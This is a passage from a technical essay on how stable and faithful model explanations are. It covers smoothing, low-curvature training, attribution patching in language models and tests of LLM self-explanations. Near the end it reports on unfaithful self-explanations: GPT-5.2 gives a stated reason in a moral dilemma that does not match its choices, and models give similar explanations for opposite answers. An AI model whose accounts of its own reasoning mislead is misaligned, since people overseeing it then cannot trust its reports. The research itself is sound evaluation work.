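| 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient is the better guide for rises of less than about 0.00095, and SmoothGrad is better for larger ones. SmoothGrad therefore suits an applicant who plans to save for a year and needs to know the trend. It doesn't help an engineer find out why a rounding error changed a decision, because it removes the ripple the engineer needs to see.

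A small ripple in the model's output can produce a large explanation gap. Here the gap averages 2 per unit of x, although the model and its smoothed version never differ in output by more than about 0.001. If the ripple's height and wavelength were both ten times smaller, the largest difference in output would fall to 0.0001, but the gap would still average 2. A large gap shows that smoothing has changed the slopes, which may or may not be useful to the reader.

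Whether the gradient or SmoothGrad has lower infidelity depends on the displacements. Agarwal and colleagues' formula implies that for normally distributed displacements with standard deviation σ, no attribution has lower infidelity than SmoothGrad with the same σ. As σ shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the gradient, which is the most faithful explanation for vanishingly small displacements. Choosing σ therefore means choosing the distance over which the explanation should be accurate. Increasing it improves fidelity far from the input but reduces it nearby.

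*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found this pattern with a different kind of smoothing, which takes roughly the median of the explanations of many noisy inputs instead of their mean. For some explanation methods, the smoothed versions scored slightly lower on the usual fidelity tests but much higher on tests that allow for noise in the input.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) presents a method that searches directly for explanations with a chosen balance of fidelity and stability. Stability depends on the explanations that similar inputs receive, so to explain even one input, the method must explain many others at the same time.

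Few readers can tell from a heat map how much it was smoothed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the neighbourhood a method treats as local among the assumptions studies should report. A bank using SmoothGrad could state σ in terms its applicants understand, such as "this describes changes of around $5,000".

A faithful slope would not be enough for the applicant with a debt of 0.9 whose score drops when the debt reaches 1. With σ at 0.1, the best straight line has a slope of −0.48, so it predicts that adding 0.05 of debt would lower the score by 0.024 points and adding 0.11 would lower it by 0.053. In fact, the smaller increase would not change the score, and the larger one would lower it by 0.2. SmoothGrad at this σ gives the most faithful slope for changes of that size, but the applicant would be better off knowing where the drop is.

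## Training models with low curvature

Smoothing an explanation does not change the model, so a score that drops steeply at a debt of 1 still does. The bank could instead train a model whose slopes change gradually. Its plain gradient would be stable and would describe the model that makes the decisions, rather than a smoother substitute. The softplus units of β-smoothing work here too, if the network uses them for its predictions as well as its explanations.

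Changing the model also changes its decisions. Even if the new model is as accurate as the old one, it will not be right about exactly the same applicants.

### Where a network's curvature comes from

The 2022 training method of Srinivas and colleagues starts from the layers of the network, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If each layer were a function of one variable, the chain rule would give

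f″/f′ = the sum over all layers i of (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) × f₁′ × f₂′ × … × fᵢ₋₁′

Each layer contributes its own normalised curvature to the network's, multiplied by the slopes of all the layers before it. If the first layer multiplies its input by 3 and the second is a softplus unit with a β of 10, the softplus has a normalised curvature of up to 10, but the network's can reach 30, because the input has to change only a third as much to cross the same bend. A linear layer can therefore magnify the curvature of later layers even though it has none of its own.

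For layers with many inputs and outputs, Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper limit of the same form, with each term multiplied by the width of the layer. The limit is loose, but it shows what to reduce. It also doesn't depend on the data, so a penalty based on it avoids computing Hessians at every training step, which would take a lot of computation.

They change three components of a standard network. The first is the activation unit. Ordinary softplus with a small β has a large output even at zero (69 when β is 0.01), and stacking many such layers makes this worse. Their centred softplus subtracts the offset:

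(1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2)

It approaches the ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β shrinks to zero. Training can therefore adjust how sharply the function bends in each layer by learning a β for that layer.

Spectral normalisation then divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, so that these layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The last change is to batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and can make the network very steep. Networks tended to diverge or not train at all when their batch normalisation layers also had a constant of 1, so Srinivas and colleagues capped the constant of each of these layers at a learnable value γ.

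Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus

λ_β × (the sum of all β) + λ_γ × (the sum of all log γ)

where λ_β and λ_γ set the strength of the penalty. The theoretical limit multiplies the caps together, but that product grows exponentially with depth, so the penalty adds their logarithms. If the penalty reached zero, the network would be linear.

### Lower curvature at almost the same accuracy

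The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 test images. Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, and adversarial training uses images altered to cause as much error as possible.

| Training method | Normalised curvature | Length of the gradient | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 19.7 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature method | 69.5 | 22.0 | 77.3% | 160 |
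| Penalty on the gradient's length | 89.5 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature method plus gradient penalty | 25.3 | 9.9 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 70.4 | 18.1 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 8.0 | 77.0% | 500 |

The combined method cut normalised curvature by 91% and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Random noise then changed the gradient, relative to its length, about a tenth as much as in the standard network. If normalised curvature never exceeded its average in each network, the gradient would be reliable over a distance of 0.079 in the new network, compared with 0.0074 in the standard one. If all 3,072 input values changed equally, a distance of 0.079 would let each change by only 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level.

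The low-curvature method on its own did no better than ordinary softplus with weight decay, which added no training time. Srinivas and colleagues tested the method's three components separately. Centred softplus reduced the curvature to 57, and capped batch normalisation reduced it to 66. Spectral normalisation left the curvature at 359, although it accounts for most of the method's extra training time. They warn that other networks may need all three, because one layer can become steeper to compensate for limits on another.

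*The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) instead penalizes the curvature rate, which measures how fast a model's successive derivatives grow. For sin(kx), each derivative is k times as large as the one before, so the curvature rate is log k. Multiplying the function by a constant doesn't change the rate. The penalty produced flatter models without loss of accuracy, but only on handwritten digits and a toy dataset of two crescents.

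### Penalising poor explanations during training

A developer can also penalise what matters to the reader directly. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, do this with a method called ExpO. At each training input, its fidelity penalty takes four steps:

1. Draw random points around the input.
2. Run the model on them.
3. Fit a straight-line explanation to the outputs, much as LIME does.
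4. Add the mean squared misfit to the training loss.

The misfit is h²σ⁴/2 for the parabola (h/2)x² when the points are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Plumb and colleagues used a σ of 0.5 in training, which gives a misfit of 0.125 if h is 2 and 1,250 if h is 200. A straight line has no misfit, however steep it is, so its penalty is zero.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of features. The method needs more samples than the line has coefficients, since otherwise the line can fit every point exactly, leaving no error to penalise. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

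The table compares LIME's explanations of small networks trained with and without the full penalty. The instability column gives the mean squared change in the explanation between nearby inputs, and lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Prediction error, without and with ExpO | Infidelity, without and with ExpO | Instability, without and with ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.140, 0.057 | 0.0047, 0.0012 |
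| Red wine quality | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.033, 0.0025 | 0.0013, 0.00007 |
| Crime in communities | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.110, 0.079 | 0.022, 0.005 |
| Release years of songs | 0.583, 0.557 | 0.117, 0.029 | 0.037, 0.0017 |

Fidelity and stability improved, and prediction error either fell or hardly changed. The penalty never compares the explanations of two inputs, so stability improved as a by-product of making the model easier for explanations to fit. Explanations from MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data, mostly improved too, so the benefit is not limited to the neighbourhoods used in training.

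ExpO also has a stability penalty for images, but it penalises changes in the model's output rather than in its explanation, so it would penalise a steep linear function even though the explanation never changes. On handwritten digits, the penalty cut the instability of gradient maps from 6.94 to 0.0008 and left accuracy at 99%. The drop is less impressive than it looks because the measure squares the change and depends on the gradients' scale. Making every gradient 93 times smaller would have the same effect, even if the maps agreed no better.

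Plumb and colleagues also tested whether the fidelity penalty helps people. Participants had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and they saw a new explanation after each change. The 54 people whose results were kept needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.5 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight of them found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, and 11 preferred the other model's. The two conditions used different models, so the ExpO model's prediction may have been easier to move to the target. But participants also said more often that the ExpO model's price changed as they expected, which should happen if its explanations have better fidelity.

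### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to keep predictions the same when someone tampers with the input, but it also changes the explanations. Bhusal and colleagues trained a standard version of each network, an adversarially trained version, and an adversarially trained version with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs the signals from an early layer, mixes them with learned weights, and adds the result to the original signals. Unlike SmoothGrad, the block is part of the network that makes the predictions.

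They compared explanations on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. The table uses the plain gradient as the explanation, and each cell gives the results for the standard, adversarial and smoothed adversarial versions, in that order.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 |
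| Sparsity (higher means fewer important pixels) | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Relative output measure (lower is more stable) | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more similar before and after random noise, and the smoothing block increased this similarity further. Fidelity, tested by removing the most important pixels, stayed about the same or improved for the plain gradient. On ImageNette, for example, it rose from 0.13 for the standard network to 0.19 for the smoothed adversarial one. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, however, it fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

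By the relative output measure, however, adversarial training made explanations less stable. Smoothing recovered only part of the lost stability, and almost none on CIFAR-10, although Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it restores stability. The loss may also be an artifact of the measure, which divides by the change in the model's output. Adversarial training aims to reduce that change, so the measure can get worse even if the explanations change no more than before.

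In a survey of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, the smoothed adversarial maps got the highest ratings. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.14 for trust in the classification, against 3.08 for the adversarial maps and 2.02 for the standard ones. But on both datasets in the survey, the standard network makes about half as many errors on ordinary images as the network behind the smoothed adversarial maps. The survey measured how convincing the maps looked. It didn't test whether they help people understand the model, because the students didn't have to predict what any network would do.

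Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparse. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the output of a nearly linear model can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, which tends to push small slopes to exactly zero. They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close variant of adversarial training. In experiments, larger ε also gave sparser gradients in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did not increase sparsity when the attacks were limited by the total length of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel.

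A sparse map can be unstable. The gradients of Yeh and colleagues' function, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are as sparse as possible, but the gradient switches abruptly between them. The penalty makes slopes smaller and concentrates them in fewer features, but it doesn't directly limit how fast they change.

### Larger training steps

Adversarial training and curvature penalties can make training several times slower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) achieves a similar effect with almost no extra computation by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to settle where the loss changes little as the weights change. The first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some small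 change to those weights. A network that is insensitive to small changes in its weights should therefore also have low curvature in its inputs.

The proof assumes, among other things, that training has almost converged. In tests with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on the ten classes of ImageNette, larger learning rates made gradient explanations more robust while keeping accuracy competitive. Explicitly penalising curvature gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long.

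The benefit often does not extend to explanations that use a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. These weights add up to 1, and if nearly all the weight is on one part of the image, a small change to the input may move it to another part. Larger learning rates make such concentration more likely, so they can make attention maps less stable even as they make gradients more stable. The benefit returned when Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the usual attention with a version whose weights need not add up to 1.

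### When the bank retrains its model

An applicant who spends a year following the bank's advice may find that the bank has retrained its model in the meantime. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how much explanations change when the model changes in this way and the input stays the same. They first limit the change in the weights θ when the bank continues training on slightly different data:

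‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L d / γ) + C

- L is the Lipschitz constant of the original model.
- d is the total distance between the old data points and the new ones, matched to make it as small as possible.
- γ is now the strength of weight decay.
- C is a small constant that depends on the problem.

Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term. The average change in the gradient is then at most the change in the weights times the gradient's average sensitivity to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, they show that the upper bound on this sensitivity rises with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation units. The proof assumes the loss is locally quadratic and has a single minimum, which is unrealistic for most networks, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

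Meyer and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 50 units to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. They first used data from before 2012, then retrained from scratch on all years. Retraining changed the gradient by an average of 0.150 with ReLUs, 0.102 with softplus at a β of 10, and 0.076 at a β of 5. Weight decay had a larger effect. In ReLU networks, the change fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.003 at the strongest setting. Some of that reduction may come from smaller gradients, but agreement on the most important features also improved with weight decay and with lower curvature.

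In one experiment, a ReLU network was retrained on loan applicant data after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added. The three features ranked most important by the gradient stayed the same, with the same signs, for only 7% of applicants. The figure was 18% for LIME, 19% for SHAP and 90% for SmoothGrad. A bank that cannot lower its model's curvature could therefore still use SmoothGrad to give applicants reasons that change less when the model is retrained.

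Some training choices that help keep explanations stable in one sense, either between nearby inputs or after retraining, do not help in the other. Plumb and colleagues found that weight decay had no significant effect on stability between nearby inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved stability between nearby inputs, but Meyer and colleagues found that they made gradients change more after retraining, perhaps because larger steps carry the two training runs further apart.

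*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that explanations are much more stable for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its measures draw on algorithmic stability, which is about how much the result of training changes when the training data changes. Limiting a network's slope does not by itself make gradients stable between nearby inputs. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

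### What a flat model costs

The loss of accuracy depends on the method. It was negligible for ExpO and for the low-curvature networks, but adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments. It lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points in Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, which used perturbations of total length 0.1. Bhusal and colleagues allowed a change of 0.1 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, a total length of up to 5.5. Their large loss on ImageNette is harder to explain, because they allowed a change of only 1/255 per value, and Lunk and colleagues found that training against small perturbations left accuracy comparable to that of standard training.

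The largest networks in these experiments, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, have about 26 million and 86 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models. The layer-by-layer method of Srinivas and colleagues does not cover self-attention, which transformers depend on. Even where a method can be adapted, making training take 1.6 or 3.5 times as long is a much greater obstacle for a model that takes months to train than for a credit model that takes minutes.

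Some tasks also need curvature. Suppose that a score has to fall by Δ over a distance w and stay level on either side. The slope must start at zero and return to zero, so if the curvature is at most K, the score can fall by at most Kw²/4. The curvature therefore has to reach at least

4Δ/w²

For the bank's score, which falls by 0.2 as debt rises from 1 to 1.001, this is 800,000. A model with a curvature of at most 10 would have to spread the same fall over a debt range of at least 0.28. If the risk of default really jumps at a debt of 1, that model gives many applicants in that range the wrong risk. This might barely reduce overall accuracy. If 1% of applicants are in that range and the model gets a third of their decisions wrong, accuracy falls by only about 0.3 percentage points.

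A model can make a sharp yes-or-no decision using a score with zero curvature. For example, the score 1.5 − x, with a pass mark of 0.5, approves debts below 1 and refuses those above. The score has to curve when the boundary between approval and refusal bends. If the correct boundary is a circle of radius R, the normalised curvature on it must be at least 1/R, which is 100 for a radius of 0.01, and rescaling the scores cannot lower it.

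On CIFAR-100, curvature fell by 91% with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that most of the standard network's curvature was unnecessary. A bank can't assume the same of its own data, but it can train a low-curvature model and check the errors near any threshold where it suspects a jump. If it finds a real one, it could write the jump as a separate rule and use the low-curvature model for everything else. Its letters could then state both the rule and a stable slope.

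## Explanations of language models across similar prompts

A bank might describe each applicant in a paragraph and ask a language model whether to approve the loan. The paragraph can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, because the model reads it as a sequence of tokens, and the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one token. Researchers therefore have to decide which prompts count as similar before they can measure whether similar prompts get similar explanations.

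### What counts as nearby

Comparing explanations across paraphrases of a prompt shows how much they depend on wording that should not matter. But the model's answer may change too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. When the answer changes, the explanation usually should too, so a fair test compares explanations across paraphrases that get the same answer.

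Changing a few tokens can reverse a text's meaning, as deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" does. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how often edits flipped explanations that score each token's importance. Replacing words with synonyms flipped about 2 to 3% of explanations. Deleting words flipped 83% for encoders, which read a whole text and classify it, and 20% for decoders, which generate text one token at a time. Some of the flips caused by deletions may be correct, because deleting words often changes what the text means.

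Edits also have no common unit of size. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a language model to grade the strength of edits, and rates more than half of those in existing test sets as weak. A high consistency score on such a set may only mean that the test was easy.

The third option is to measure distance inside the model. A language model turns tokens into activations, which are vectors of real numbers that can change by any amount. Gradients and curvature therefore have their usual meaning, and describe how the rest of the network responds when one intermediate result changes. But most points between the activations of two prompts don't correspond to any possible prompt.

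### Estimating the effect of an internal change

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a language model produced an answer. They run the model on two prompts, such as one about Barcelona and Spain and one about Beijing and China. They repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how much the output changes. Every replacement needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

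Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation, δ is the change in it, and M is the output score, then

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ

This is the tangent approximation again, applied to an activation instead of an input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write its error as

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δ·H(a)δ + remainder

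where H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation. The remainder is at most T‖δ‖³/6, where T is again the largest rate at which the Hessian changes. The leading error is therefore the curvature term, as it is for any straight-line explanation. But describing a smaller region is no longer an option, because the two prompts fix δ and the estimate has to cover the whole distance between them.

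In 2024, Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One involves attention weights. When a weight is close to 1, small changes to its input barely affect it, so its gradient is almost zero even if a large change would bring the weight close to 0. For example, suppose a weight follows the S-shaped logistic curve and patching moves its input from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.02. Adding the curvature term at 6 raises the prediction to just 0.10, because the curve bends most sharply at lower inputs.

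The other failure occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes the estimated total 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues fixed the first failure by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For the second, they repeated the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates. Both fixes reduced the number of missed components in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but neither guarantees finding every component.

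Zhang and Wang instead calculate the curvature term and add it to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. They can also split δ into several steps and correct each one. In the logistic example, using five steps gives a predicted fall of 0.92, close to the true 0.88. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something.

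| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error, because δ was too large for the curvature at the starting point to describe the whole path. The factual recall results are harder to explain. Five steps removed less than a tenth of the error in both of these models, although the estimate should become exact for any smooth model with enough steps. On a smaller Gemma model, Integrated Gradients with ten steps left almost the same error as five corrected steps (40.6% and 40.7%). Either the gradients of these networks change over very short distances, or something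 besides curvature contributes to the error.

The relevant curvature is that of the whole network downstream of a component. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate gives a score for flagging doubtful results, with a suggested threshold of 0.3. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it only 27th. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

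### When a paraphrase uses different parts of the model

Even exact patching effects vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) calculated them for every connection in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, which estimates the effects linearly, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the model itself, and the linear estimate adds more.

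Researchers usually average these effects over many prompts and keep the most important connections, which they call a circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.56 when they resampled the data. This suggests that rewording prompts changes circuits fairly little.

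In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a separate circuit for each prompt. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to a singular or plural noun, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, so the model may process two sentences very differently even when they look similar to a reader. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when Wu and colleagues patched it into another sentence. Méloux and colleagues had not paraphrased this task's prompts because they were so simple, and in other tasks, averaging over many prompts can hide such groups.

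### Why Lipschitz bounds do not apply to free text

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes highlights, which mark important parts of the input, from explanations in ordinary sentences and from chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Highlights can be numerical scores, but a paraphrase may have more tokens than the original, so the two sets of scores can't be subtracted directly, and researchers compare rankings instead. For the attribution method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the rankings before and after paraphrasing had a correlation of 0.69, and the five most important parts of the prompt had an overlap of 0.86.

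Written explanations can't be subtracted from each other as numerical ones can, so a Lipschitz ratio can't be calculated from them directly. Software can first convert them into vectors, but the ratio would then depend on the software as much as on the model. The curvature bounds don't apply to a written explanation, because it is not a slope of the model's output. The model generates it token by token, and it need not match the calculation that produced the answer.

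*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows that the similarity between a model's explanations can be misleadingly high when its answers differ. Eight models answered factual questions after reading a document that contradicted the correct answer, under instructions that gave the document more or less weight. In the 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question, the average similarity between its two explanations was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. One model gave the same facts about a Japanese astronomer twice, but leaned towards the document's claim that he was a politician in one case and rejected it in the other.

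The study is small, and part of the result may come from the measure. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that vector comparisons can place contradictory claims close together. It instead splits each explanation into claims and has another model estimate the probability that each claim implies its counterpart. This method can tell a paraphrase from a contradiction, but it can't tell whether a claim contradicts its counterpart or is just about something else. For example, "income was too low" would be about equally far from "income was high enough" and "the balance was too low".

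Random variation between runs can also make explanations differ, as it did for LIME. *RobustExplain* (2026) made small changes to users' histories and compared the recommendations' written explanations before and after. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.59 and similarity of structure 0.37. Overall robustness fell by only 1.7% between mild and severe changes, so much of the difference between explanations may have been random. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) removes this randomness by always choosing the most probable next token, then reports the share of paraphrased prompts that get the most common response. This measure works for short answers, but long explanations are rarely identical even when they agree.

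### Testing explanations on related questions

A more useful test avoids comparing the texts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
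3. An observer, which is another language model, sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the related question.
4. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, five observers and 7,000 pairs of questions, this percentage ranged from 11% to 37%. It fell as Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ, so these explanations are local too. Rewording the model's role, for example from physician to cardiologist, made no significant difference for the one model they tested. This shows that the explanations stayed about equally useful on average, though individual patients' explanations may still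 have changed.

Much of the explanations' value may come from their general plausibility. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. This drop is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, but most of the benefit did not depend on that information. Some of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. The two strongest observers gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12.

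People also benefit from self-explanations when predicting model behavior, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), but how much they benefit depends on how the researchers construct the related questions.

All five observers predicted the model's answer wrongly after reading 5 to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some observers might have been wrong without them. The average score was lowest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. If GPT-5.2 had given the same explanation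 for both dilemmas, the explanation would have been perfectly stable but wrong about the second. An explanation that it spares the women when the numbers are equal would be just as stable and would predict both choices.
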